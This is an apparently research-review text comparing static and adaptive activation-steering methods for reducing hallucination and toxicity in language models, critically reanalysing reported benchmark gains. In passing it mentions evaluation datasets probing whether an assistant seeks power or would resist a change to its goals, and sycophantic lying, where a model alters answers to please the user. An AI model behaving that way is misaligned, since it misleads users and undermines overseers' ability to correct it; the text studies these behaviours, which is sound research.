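A vector that separates the groups well can still steer the model in the opposite direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered single attention heads in three newer models and found vectors that did this consistently. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one head ranked a wealth-seeking answer above its opposite 97% of the time, yet adding its vector made the model less wealth-seeking. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present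 in the activations but not aligned with the output, so steering has no effect.

Torop and colleagues could often correct the reversed heads without an adaptive method. They checked whether steering a head strengthened or weakened the concept in later heads, flipped the vector's sign if it weakened the concept, and applied the flipped vectors to every input. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 3 12B answered truthfully 71% of the time both without steering and with ordinary Inference-Time Intervention, and 82% of the time with the flipped signs. The correction improved results in 27 of 30 experiments across five concepts. Some failures of static steering therefore come from errors in building the vector, and a better static vector can fix them.

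### Strength and the choice of tokens

The evidence that steering fails because it uses the same strength for every input is weaker. Braun found that the lengths of the difference vectors, relative to their average, varied about as much in datasets that are easy to steer as in those that are hard to steer, and concluded that direction is the main problem. If steering failed because some inputs need much larger shifts than others, one might expect the lengths to vary more in the hard datasets. This test is indirect, because the distance between the two written answers in a training pair may differ from the shift a new question needs.

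Increasing the steering strength to move resistant inputs can degrade the text. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

Strong steering can cause hallucination. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered the sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity of summaries written by thirteen models. At strengths above 2, the models invented facts that suited the target. Sentiment vectors led to more invention than readability vectors, and larger models tolerated more steering. A safe strength for one vector and model may therefore be too high for another, but these results do not show how much the best strength varies between inputs.

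Tan and colleagues' experiments and those on the 36 datasets score only a single answer token, so they don't test whether every token needs the correction. A proper test would apply the same vector to all tokens in one condition and only to selected tokens in another, then compare the errors in full answers.

### From personality questions to hallucination

Most of Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets contain questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, for example whether it wants more power or would accept a change to its goals. Many of these questions have no factually correct answer. TruthfulQA is one of the 40, but the conclusion that hallucination corrections fail for the same reasons is mostly an inference.

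*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the direction separating true from false statements changes with the layer and the instructions, and that it appears in earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning questions. A vector taken from one layer and one kind of question may therefore work poorly on other errors.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) derives one direction from fifty general questions and uses it to tell correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.693. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. One direction can therefore carry some information about correctness in general, but this is a detection result and doesn't show whether steering along that direction would help.

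*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested both detection and steering. For detection, it trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55, close to guessing, on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of these together worked well on each of them. Poor transfer therefore does not rule out a shared direction, because training on one kind of truth can fail to find it.

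The direction shared across domains steered worse than directions specific to one domain. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the shared direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, equivalent to raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 5% or lowering them by 7%. The shared direction also mixed factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone did even more harm, so a direction shared only by factual domains might do better.

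Domain-specific steering did almost nothing when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. It mainly made the model more confident in answers it already had right, so matching the direction to the domain was not enough to correct mistakes.

### Do clusters call for separate corrections?

A shared direction can help every cluster of difference vectors, because clustering means only that some vectors resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The papers on Adaptive Activation Steering, Mixture-of-Steering Vectors and Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering all report clusters. Such clusters are often used to argue for adaptive steering, on the grounds that each needs its own correction, but they don't establish that need.

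A two-dimensional plot can exaggerate the disagreement between groups. Suppose one group of questions gives the difference (10, 1) and another gives (10, −1). They are only 11 degrees apart, and the vector (10, 0) works almost perfectly for both. Principal component analysis, a common way to draw such plots, subtracts the mean. With groups of equal size, the mean is (10, 0), which is both the direction the groups share and the static steering vector. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the two groups look like opposites.

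Ordinary cosine similarity can also mislead, because it counts thousands of dimensions in which activations barely vary. When Ying and colleagues used it to predict how well a probe would transfer to another dataset, it explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that gives more weight to the dimensions in which the data vary explained 98%.

The clusters may also reflect the topic or the answer format. Questions about medicine and law use different words, and some of that difference can remain after subtraction. Format alone can change a vector a lot. Braun and colleagues computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, and the cosine similarity between two formats' vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. No format was clearly better on average, but they found that different formats often succeeded on different questions, so choosing the right vector for each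 input could help somewhat.

An experiment could settle the matter by comparing four ways of building vectors from the same questions:

- one vector from all questions
- one vector for each cluster
- one vector for each of several random groups, equal in number and size to the clusters
- one vector for each topic or answer format.

The cluster vectors would have to beat both the single vector and the vectors from random groups on new questions, including questions in formats absent from training. If vectors based on topic or format did equally well, clustering would add nothing beyond sorting questions by those labels. Researchers should also test each cluster's questions with the other clusters' vectors. If the questions improve just as much, they do not need separate corrections.

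The comparison also has to hold side effects equal. In the four-question example, a vector for questions 1 and 2 alone would be (4, 1), about four times as long as the shared vector, so it would shift the activations much more at the same $\alpha$. To equalize side effects, *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) adjusts each vector's strength until all the vectors change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount.

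Luo and colleagues also show why beating a random direction is not enough. On Qwen3-14B, a vector against sycophancy shifted the logit difference by 4.23 on average, while 95% of purely random directions shifted it by less than 2.35. When they rebuilt the vector from the same pairs with randomly flipped signs, the 95th percentile rose to 4.12, and many of the rebuilt vectors still pointed largely along the original. Vectors from random groups of questions would probably resemble the shared vector too, so if cluster vectors clearly outperformed them, that would be good evidence that the clusters matter.

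## Adjusting how strongly to steer

The simplest adaptive methods fix the steering directions in advance and adjust only the strength for each input. Most use a probe, steering strongly when the activations resemble those of false answers and weakly or not at all when they resemble those of true ones. Some methods for vision-language models instead use the output's sensitivity to the image. Adjusting the strength could spare correct answers from unnecessary changes. But a probe estimates how likely an answer is to be false, which may not indicate how far its activations need to move.

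### Adaptive Activation Steering

Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of static directions on LLaMA-7B appears above, designed Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT) to vary both the strength and the mix of directions. They build it from TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers:

1. For each question, they average the last-token activations of the true answers and subtract the average for the false answers.
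2. They sort these difference vectors into three clusters with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of several centres and moves each centre to the mean of its vectors.
3. For each cluster, they train one probe per attention head and keep the 24 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. During generation, each of these probes scores its head's current activation, and the score sets the strength.

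For a single head with output $a$, the rule is

$$a' = a + \sum_{c=1}^{C} \alpha\,\big(1 - p_c(a) + \beta\big)\,v_c$$

Here $p_c(a)$ is the truthfulness score from cluster $c$'s probe, between 0 and 1, and $v_c$ is the steering vector, by default the probe's own weights. A positive constant $\beta$ keeps some steering even when the score is 1. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0$, a score of 0.9 gives a shift of $v_c$, and a score of 0.2 gives a shift of $8v_c$.

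ACT adds up the vectors of all clusters rather than selecting one. If the three probes give scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the head's activation shifts by $v_1 + 5v_2 + 8v_3$. The low third score means that the third probe classifies the activation as untruthful, whether or not the question resembles those in the third cluster. A question about law could therefore get its largest push from a probe trained mostly on mistaken identities.

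ACT lengthened a run through TruthfulQA by about 2%, from 18.16 to 18.53 minutes. Unlike Inference-Time Intervention, ACT can't be saved into the model's biases, because its shift changes with the input.

### What ACT gained and where the gain came from

On LLaMA-7B, ACT did much better than static steering on written answers and no better at ranking ready-made ones:

| | True (%) | True\*Info (%) | Informative (%) | MC1 (%) |
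|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.0 | 23.1 | 96 | 25.3 |
| Inference-Time Intervention, difference of means | 38.1 | 29.9 | 78 | 28.7 |
| ACT | 58.0 | 42.3 | 73 | 28.8 |

Dividing True\*Info by True, as before, suggests that the share of uninformative answers rose from about 4% to 27%. This estimate is rough because the same results include an impossible score for mean-centring.

ACT does not make every model less informative. On LLaMA 2-Chat, True\*Info rose from 48.6% to 65.5%, and the same division gives 79% informative answers before steering and 89% after. Examples from this model show both good and doubtful corrections. It recommended defibrillation for a cardiac flatline without steering, but correctly advised against it with ACT. Asked for the surname of a famous New York businessman called Bernie, it answered "Bernie Sanders" without steering and "I have no comment" with ACT,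 an answer that counts as true.

Wang and colleagues also had ten experts judge the answers, who rated 23.4% of LLaMA-7B's answers as true without steering and 47.9% with ACT. This gain of about 25 points is smaller than the 34 points measured with the automatic judge. On LLaMA 2-Chat, the gain was slightly larger in the experts' ratings than in the automatic judge's.

ACT changes two things at once, and an ablation separates them. The figures are True\*Info on LLaMA-7B:

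| | Fixed strength | Adaptive strength |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Three cluster vectors | 40.4 | 42.3 |

Adaptive strength adds about two points in each row, or about 16 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, while the cluster vectors add almost 13 points. With a fixed strength, the cluster vectors are a static intervention, because the formula adds $\alpha(v_1 + v_2 + v_3)$ to every input. Most of ACT's advantage over a single vector therefore does not depend on adapting to the input.

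The advantage may not depend on the clusters either. Each cluster has its own 24 heads, so a method with three clusters can steer up to 72 heads. Three probes trained on different questions may also together give a better direction than one. The comparison with random groups proposed above would test this.

With only 40 training questions, ACT reached 39.1% True\*Info, compared with 28.6% for Inference-Time Intervention. Putting those 40 questions in the prompt without steering gave 39.5%. Adding Inference-Time Intervention to that prompt did not change the score, while adding ACT raised it to 46.6%. The gain in True\*Info was smaller on the largest model, LLaMA-65B. With examples in the prompt, ACT raised it only from 48.8% to 50.4%, although true answers rose from 58.1% to 72.3%.

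Wang and colleagues tested whether ACT transfers by applying its vectors and settings from TruthfulQA to two other datasets. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 50.6% to 52.5% on Natural Questions and from 35.0% to 36.9% on MMLU. They did not compare ACT with a static method in these tests. Li and colleagues' static intervention had gained 4.7 points on Natural Questions, though from a lower starting score, so these results give no evidence that ACT transfers better.

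### Rewinding an answer

ACT adjusts its strength as the model writes, but it can't remove a wrong word the model has already written. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), which can. FASB waits for part of the answer before deciding whether to steer, because the question alone reveals little. The researchers' probes gave most TruthfulQA questions truthfulness scores between 0.3 and 0.5, too close together to decide which ones needed steering.

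FASB uses one probe per head, trained on written questions and answers, and keeps the 24 most accurate heads. After each new token, it averages their estimates that the answer is going wrong:

$$d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1 - p_j), \qquad r = \begin{cases}\alpha d & \text{if } d > \beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $d$ exceeds the threshold $\beta$, FASB deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates from there, adding $r$ times the probe's weights to each chosen head. With $\alpha = 60$ and $\beta = 0.4$, FASB does not steer when $d$ is 0.35, but it steers with a strength $r$ of 27 when $d$ is 0.45 and 42 when $d$ is 0.7. It rewinds at most once and keeps the same strength for the rest of the answer. It first checks at the tenth token, so it does not correct shorter answers.

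Cheng and colleagues tested FASB on LLaMA 2 7B Chat. The last three rows each change one part of it:

| | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 | 33.4 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 76.1 | 38.3 |
| FASB | 80.6 | 48.7 |
| Fixed strength on flagged answers | 82.1 | 43.0 |
| No rewinding | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 |

FASB produced almost as many true answers as Inference-Time Intervention (93.9% against 94.5%) and a larger share of informative ones (85.8% against 80.6%). For written answers, using a fixed strength on flagged answers scored slightly higher than adapting the strength. Adapting it helped on MC1, perhaps because MC1 uses ready-made answers like those in the probes' training data.

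FASB may also leave few answers unsteered. At a threshold of 0.4, Cheng and colleagues counted 407 detections. If they counted them on one of the two test halves, which have about 409 questions each, FASB flagged nearly every answer. A threshold of zero flags every answer at the first check, and True\*Info was still 78.2%. Small differences between settings are hard to interpret, since thresholds of 0 and 0.3 gave the same True and Info scores, while 0.2 gave a True\*Info of only 74.0%.

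The unsteered baseline is also a problem. At a threshold of 0.9, FASB should rarely intervene, so its scores should match those of the unsteered model. Yet it scored 54.9% on True\*Info, compared with 66.5% for the unsteered model, and only 84.4% of its answers were informative, compared with 99.5%. A very weak steering strength of 2 gave similar results. The unsteered model may have been run under a different set-up, which would make FASB's gain over no steering uncertain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering without rewinding is worse than not steering, but its True\*Info score of 62.1% is well above the 54.9% that FASB scored when it should rarely have intervened.

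Their comparison with ACT uses results from different models. The MC1 of 28.8% they list for ACT comes from the older LLaMA-7B. Wang and colleagues report 36.7% for ACT on LLaMA 2-Chat, still well below FASB's 48.7%.

Rewinding requires generating ten extra tokens per flagged answer, and a chatbot that shows text as it writes would have to hold back the last ten. Cheng and colleagues also tried waiting for the complete answer and regenerating all of it if necessary. This scored 82.0% but roughly doubled the computation for flagged answers. The maximum strength also needs careful tuning. At $\alpha = 100$, 97.8% of FASB's answers were true, but only 18.5% were informative.

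On other datasets, static steering accounted for most of the improvement. Using vectors and probes from TruthfulQA, Inference-Time Intervention raised the multiple-choice score on Natural Questions from 49.5% to 56.5%, and FASB raised it to 59.3%. On TriviaQA, Inference-Time Intervention raised the score from 61.2% to 66.5%, and FASB raised it to 67.6%.

### A gate for every token

FASB applies one strength to the whole rewritten passage, although only a few words may be wrong. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, set the strength separately for each token and layer. Their method, DSAS, blends the original activation $t$ with the steered one $T(t)$:

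$$t' = \big(1 - h(t)\big)\,t + h(t)\,T(t)$$

A small classifier at each layer outputs the gate $h(t)$, a number between 0 and 1. When $T$ adds a vector $\lambda v$, the rule becomes $t' = t + h(t)\,\lambda v$. With $\lambda = 2$, a gate value of 0.05 adds $0.1v$, and a value of 0.9 adds $1.8v$. If earlier layers have already moved a token away from the unwanted behaviour, the gate values in later layers tend to be lower, so those layers steer it less.

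Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained each gate on 32 sentences with the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral ones. They used the average activation of each sentence because they had no labels for individual words.

The language-model experiments with DSAS measured toxicity, not hallucination. On Qwen 2.5 7B, 29.4% of continuations were toxic without steering, 14.2% with Contrastive Activation Addition, and 9.8% when DSAS controlled its strength. MMLU accuracy was almost the same with both steering methods. The gates classified new comments correctly 76% to 80% of the time. Within toxic posts, they ranked a word that people had marked as toxic above an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time.

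False statements are probably harder to detect this way. An insult is often recognisable from the word alone, but whether "Sydney" is an error depends on the claim being made, since it is Australia's largest city but not its capital.

They also compared DSAS with MERA, which calculates the smallest shift that brings a probe's estimate of unwanted behaviour down to an acceptable level. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$, this shift is

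$$\Delta h = -\,\frac{\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b - \tau)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

where $\tau$ is the logit of the highest acceptable probability. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and the limit is 50%, so $\tau = 0$. An activation with a logit of 2 then moves by 2, and one with a logit of 4 moves by 4. The corresponding probabilities are 88% and 98%, so ACT's rule would treat the two almost alike. On Qwen 2.5 7B, MERA left 15.3% of continuations toxic, compared with 18.8% for Inference-Time Intervention alone and 13.8% when DSAS controlled its strength.

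A gate can look better than another simply because it steers more or fewer tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by fixing the vector, the strength and the share of tokens that each method may steer. One of the paper's gates picks the tokens least aligned with the target behaviour. The other also keeps a running average of recent misalignment, so it steers more for a long drift than for a single misaligned token. Both changed behaviour more than the other gates tested, and the running average helped most when the gate could steer only a few tokens. The targets include toxicity and emotion but not truthfulness, so this comparison has yet to be done for hallucination.

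### When the probe is wrong

All these methods depend on how well the probe or gate separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose also that steering repairs a third of the wrong answers it is applied to and spoils a tenth of the right ones. The probe decides which answers to steer and is equally accurate on right and wrong answers:

| | Wrong answers steered | Right answers steered | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
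|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer everything | 300 | 700 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Probe 80% accurate | 240 | 140 | 80 | 14 | 66 |
| Probe 60% accurate | 180 | 280 | 60 | 28 | 32 |
| Probe 50% accurate | 150 | 350 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

Steering with an 80% accurate probe gives more than twice the benefit of static steering. With a 60% accurate probe, the benefit is nearly the same as that of static steering, and with a probe no better than chance, it is half that of static steering.

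Probes do very well on data like their training data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested a simple linear probe on three models and three datasets, including TruthfulQA, and got an average AUROC of 0.952. They used ready-made true and false texts and limit their conclusions to that setting, because activations may differ when a model writes its own text. This difference applies to ACT and FASB, whose probes are trained mainly on the last token of complete written answers but then score the model's own unfinished ones, such as "The capital of Australia is", which is not yet true or false.

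A new topic can cause a larger drop in detector performance. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained detectors on one of six domains at a time. The average AUROC was 0.783 within the training domain and 0.563 in the others, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that truthfulness probes generally fail on new tasks, although they transfer better between tasks whose probes rely on the same parts of the activation.

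A probe can rank answers in the wrong order. Ying and colleagues trained one on statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. On ordinary true and false statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28, which means it usually ranked a false statement as more truthful than a true one. With this probe, a method that steers by $1 - p$ would tend to steer most strongly on true statements. Joint training avoids this, but only for the kinds of truth and lying that developers have thought of.

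Failures can be milder when the classifier is unsure. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training activations, the gates gave values around 0.5 for everything, and DSAS became ordinary static steering at about half strength. But a probe that is confidently wrong on an unfamiliar topic would leave false answers alone and steer correct ones at nearly full strength.

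ACT and FASB normally steer along the probe's own weights $\theta$, and adding $r\theta$ to an activation raises the probe's logit by $r\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ whether or not the answer improves. Checking whether the correction worked therefore requires a separate detector or a comparison with the facts.

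## Choosing among several steering vectors

When a steering vector points the wrong way for an input, adjusting its strength does not fix this, so some methods also adapt the direction to the input. They choose among several stored vectors, compute a new vector from the input's activations, or update the vector as the model generates text. However, these methods can apply the wrong correction to an input that a static vector would have left nearly unchanged.

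### A router over stored vectors

*Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026, describes a method with one vector for each cluster of errors:

1. It takes the differences between activations for correct and hallucinated answers, as Contrastive Activation Addition does.
2. K-means sorts these differences into clusters, and each cluster supplies a steering vector.
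3. A small network, the router, learns to weight the vectors according to the prompt. The router is sparse, meaning that most weights are zero.
4. For a new prompt, the method combines the selected vectors and adds the result to the activations.

ACT, by contrast, always adds the vectors of all its clusters.

In the four-question example above, questions 1 and 2 had an average difference of (4, 1), and questions 3 and 4 had (−4, 1). Suppose a router weights these two vectors for question 1. With 90% of the weight on the first vector, it adds (3.2, 1), which is close to the right correction. With equal weights, it adds (0, 1), the same as the static vector. With 90% on the second vector, it adds (−3.2, 1), which pushes the answer in the wrong direction.

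*MAST* (2026) reports a similar cancellation in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, where the direction computed without clustering was nearly perpendicular to every cluster's direction. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) also combines clusters for each input, but it removes hallucination directions from the activations instead of adding truthful ones. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retrieves stored vectors by the meaning of the question.

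### Does the router correct errors or recognise topics?

The main test of MoSV uses *DefAn* (Rahman, Usman and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions with short, definite answers, such as which team was runner-up in the 2010 World Cup. On 10,615 of these questions, the unsteered model matched the reference answer exactly 19.7% of the time. One static vector added 0.3 points, which could be chance. With eight vectors, the model scored 22.1% using the learned router and 17.4% using random selection.

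Routing matters in this test. Suppose each prompt receives one vector, the learned router always picks the right one, and random routing picks each of the eight equally often. A wrong vector must then lower the score by about 3 points on average to produce the observed loss. On these assumptions, a router has to choose correctly about 55% of the time to break even with no steering, and about 61% of the time to beat the static vector.

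The gain is also small, at about 255 questions, or 3% of those the unsteered model got wrong. About 78% of the answers are still wrong.

*Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)* reports that the clusters match DefAn's eight domains, although K-means received no domain labels. The domains are the World Cup, the Australian census, Nobel prizes, the Oscars, membership of world organisations, university rankings, conference venues and mathematics. The paper uses this match to explain why combining vectors works. But most domains also have their own type of answer: names for Nobel prizes, dates for membership, places for conferences and numbers for rankings. The router may simply identify the domain and select a vector that favours the right type of answer.

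Answering in the expected format raises exact-match scores even if the answers are no more factually accurate than before, because a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero. On DefAn, Rahman and colleagues found that between 6% and 95% of responses, depending on the model, departed from what the prompt asked for. To tell whether a gain comes from better factual accuracy or better formatting, researchers could score the facts independently of the format and compare the learned router with a rule that assigns vectors by domain label.

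The training and test questions may also overlap. DefAn's public set has 52,875 prompts outside mathematics, but these are only 3,525 distinct questions, each worded 15 ways. Unless two thirds of the 10,615 test prompts were mathematics problems, some must have been rewordings of each other. The MoSV abstract does not describe how the prompts were split, and a random split would put different wordings of the same question in both the training and test sets. Even a split by question would leave the same eight domains in both sets. Testing the router on a domain left out of training would show how it handles a new kind of question.

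The repeated wordings also make the evidence weaker than the reported p-value of 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ suggests. That value is about what one gets by treating all 10,615 prompts as independent, even though some are rewordings of others. The rewordings are not equivalent to exact duplicates, because the models that Rahman and colleagues tested often answered them inconsistently.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, tested stored vectors on TruthfulQA. Their router mixes the cluster vectors $c_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$ that depend on the question's activation $h$, and a small network adds a further adjustment:

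$$v(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j(h)\,c_j + U\beta(h)$$

The columns of $U$ are the main directions of variation in the training differences, and $\beta(h)$ sets how far to move along each. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of true answers rose from 48.4% without steering to 50.9% with one global vector and 54.3% with the full mixture. The percentages match a test set of 409 questions, so the mixture gave 14 more true answers than the global vector. This comparison does not separate the router's effect from that of the extra adjustment, and it does not count uninformative answers.

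### Scaling the input's own activations

Semantics-Adaptive Dynamic Intervention (SADI) stores no steering vector. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, use contrastive pairs only to decide which parts of the model to change. They average the differences between correct and incorrect answers at the last token, select the $K$ components with the largest average differences, and record them in a mask $M$ of ones and zeros. For a new input with activations $A$, they compute

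$$A' = A + \delta\,(A \odot M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and $\delta$ sets the strength. With a mask of (1, 0, 1) and $\delta = 0.5$, the activation (2, −1, 4) becomes (3, −1, 6), and (−2, 3, 1) becomes (−3, 3, 1.5). The first number rises for one input and falls for the other.

SADI therefore amplifies the existing values of the selected components, whatever their sign. If correct answers usually have a positive value in some component and the current input has a negative one, the formula makes it more negative. The contrastive pairs contain information about the usual sign, but the mask discards it.

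Wang and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 2 7B Chat. Scaling attention heads worked best overall. In the table, the "fixed vector" variant replaces the input's activations in the formula with the average difference from the training pairs, and the "random heads" variant scales heads chosen at random. The column for tuned static steering shows the better result of Inference-Time Intervention and Contrastive Activation Addition.

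| Score (%) | No steering | Tuned static steering | Fixed vector | Random heads | SADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 65.1 | 74.7 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 79.8 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 50.9 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 88.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 41.6 | 43.2 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |

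Wang and colleagues conclude from the fixed-vector column that adapting to the input matters, but that column understates static steering, since the tuned static methods did far better on COPA and StoryCloze. An average difference is probably much smaller than a full activation, so the same $\delta$ would have a weaker effect. SADI beats tuned static steering by 5.1 points on StoryCloze but by only 0.8 on TriviaQA, the table's only test of factual recall. Scaling random heads also produced more than half of SADI's gain on TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the researchers paired each correct answer with a blank, so the mask may select heads that respond to the presence of an answer rather than its truth.

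On TruthfulQA, with five examples in the prompt, scaling heads raised True\*Info from 66.5% to 76.6%. Scaling the residual stream raised MC1 from 33.4% to 67.1% but lowered True\*Info to 25.4%.

The unsteered scores in this experiment, including the 99.5% of informative answers, are the same as the ones Cheng and colleagues list for FASB. If they took the scores from this experiment, the five examples in its prompt could explain why their unsteered model did so much better than FASB did when FASB should rarely have intervened.

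### Generating a correction for each question

TruthFlow trains a network to produce a steering vector from the question alone. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TruthFlow*, pair each training question's last-token activation $h$ with a correction $d$, the average activation over a correct answer minus the average over an incorrect one. They then train the network by flow matching, a technique best known from image generation. The network learns the velocity that carries a point along the straight line from $h$ to $d$:

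$$z_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,d, \qquad \text{velocity} = d - h$$

Suppose a question has $h = (1, 3)$ and correction $d = (2, 1)$. The velocity from $h$ to $d$ is (1, −2), and the point halfway along the line is (1.5, 2). For a new question, $d$ is unknown, so the method starts at $h$ and follows the predicted velocities from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. The end point is the estimated correction. The method then keeps only the part of this vector that lies along the main directions (usually 10 to 20) of the training corrections, and adds it at every token in one layer.

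Wang and colleagues trained on 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other 409. True\*Info rose on all six models, by between 1.3 points on LLaMA 2 13B and 15.0 on Gemma 2 9B. They also trained a version on the whole of TruthfulQA and applied it to three other question sets. The table gives True\*Info in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| | No steering | Inference-Time Intervention | TruthFlow |
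|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48.0 | 49.3 | 61.2 |
| HaluEval | 33.9 | 16.1 | 33.9 |
| Natural Questions | 50.4 | 38.1 | 51.2 |
| TriviaQA | 55.4 | 46.9 | 56.5 |

Hardly any of TruthFlow's 13-point gain transferred, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as exceptional generalisation. The share of true answers rose by less than one point on each of the three sets. TruthFlow did avoid the static method's heavy losses, which is useful.

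The source of the gain on TruthfulQA is also unclear. Without the final filtering step, TruthFlow scored 48.2% on Llama 3, almost the same as the unsteered model. On Gemma 2 it scored 64.7%, compared with 58.3% unsteered and 73.4% with the filter. The filter uses the same directions for every question, so adapting the vector to each question did little by itself on Llama 3. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, warns that filtering a fixed vector in this way does not make it adaptive. The right comparison would be a static vector with the same filter, layer and tuned strength. Changing the layer alone moved True\*Info between 44.3% and 61.2%.

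In Weng and colleagues' later test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthFlow raised true answers from 48.4% to 49.9%, a gain of six questions.

### A new direction at every denoising step

TruthFlow computes its vector once and keeps it for the whole answer. TRACESTEER recomputes the vector as the answer develops, which suits diffusion language models because they predict all the missing tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right. These models start with a row of blanks. At each step they fill in every blank, keep the most confident predictions and blank out the rest, so every step produces a complete draft.

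Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, use each draft to steer the next step:

$$\tilde H_t = H_t + \gamma_t\,\Delta H_t$$

Here $H_t$ contains the activations of the answer tokens at step $t$. The method computes $\Delta H_t$ by running the previous draft through the model up to layer 16 and comparing the result with $H_t$ using a trained attention module. Each position in the answer gets its own vector. A second trained module sets the strength $\gamma_t$, between 0 and 1, from the step number and the uncertainty of the previous predictions. The method does not steer at the first step because no draft exists yet.

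On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, True\*Info on TruthfulQA was 40.3% without steering, 42.2% with a static vector, 43.4% with a learned vector for each input, and 51.3% with TRACESTEER. On Dream-7B-Instruct, the scores were 34.7%, 40.4%, 38.2% and 48.7%, in the same order. The test set had only 122 questions, so LLaDA's rise in true answers from 49.2% to 57.4% amounts to ten more true answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When LLaDA's steering module no longer received the previous draft, the share of true answers fell to 50.0%, close to the unsteered score. But MC1 fell only from 43.4% to 41.0%, still well above the unsteered 22.1%, so feedback from the draft mattered mainly for written answers. With a fixed strength, only 45.9% of answers were true, fewer than without steering. Without the training penalty on large vectors, the share of true answers fell to 11.5%.

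Like fine-tuning, TRACESTEER trains parameters to reproduce correct answers (269 million for LLaDA and 206 million for Dream), although the original model stays unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with fine-tuning a similar number of parameters on the same answers. That comparison could show whether the steering direction needs to change.

The modules trained on TruthfulQA improved both models on five other benchmarks, but all five use multiple-choice or yes/no questions, so the models may have improved partly by handling the answer format better. In a separate comparison on 122 MMLU questions, TRACESTEER raised LLaDA's accuracy from 63.9% to 95.1%. A few examples in the prompt had already raised it to 85.2%, which suggests that many of the original errors did not come from missing knowledge.

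### Data, training and unfamiliar inputs

Most of these methods need pairs of good and bad answers, a requirement that *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls an inherent limitation of existing steering methods. TRACESTEER needs only correct answers, but someone still has to check them. The methods differ more in what they train:

| | What the input determines | Training examples | Trained components |
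|---|---|---|---|
| MoSV | Choice and mix of stored vectors | Contrastive pairs | Small router |
| FineSteer | Mix of stored vectors, plus an adjustment | Contrastive pairs | Router and small network |
| SADI | The activations to scale | About 150 pairs on COPA | None |
| TruthFlow | A new vector for each question | 408 questions with answer pairs | Flow network |
| TRACESTEER | A new vector at each step and position | 572 questions with correct answers | 206 to 269 million parameters |

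SADI still needs tuning on held-out data because the best number of heads and steering strength vary between tasks. The other methods can be quick to train. Weng and colleagues trained FineSteer on Llama 3 8B in 113 seconds and TruthFlow in 156 seconds.

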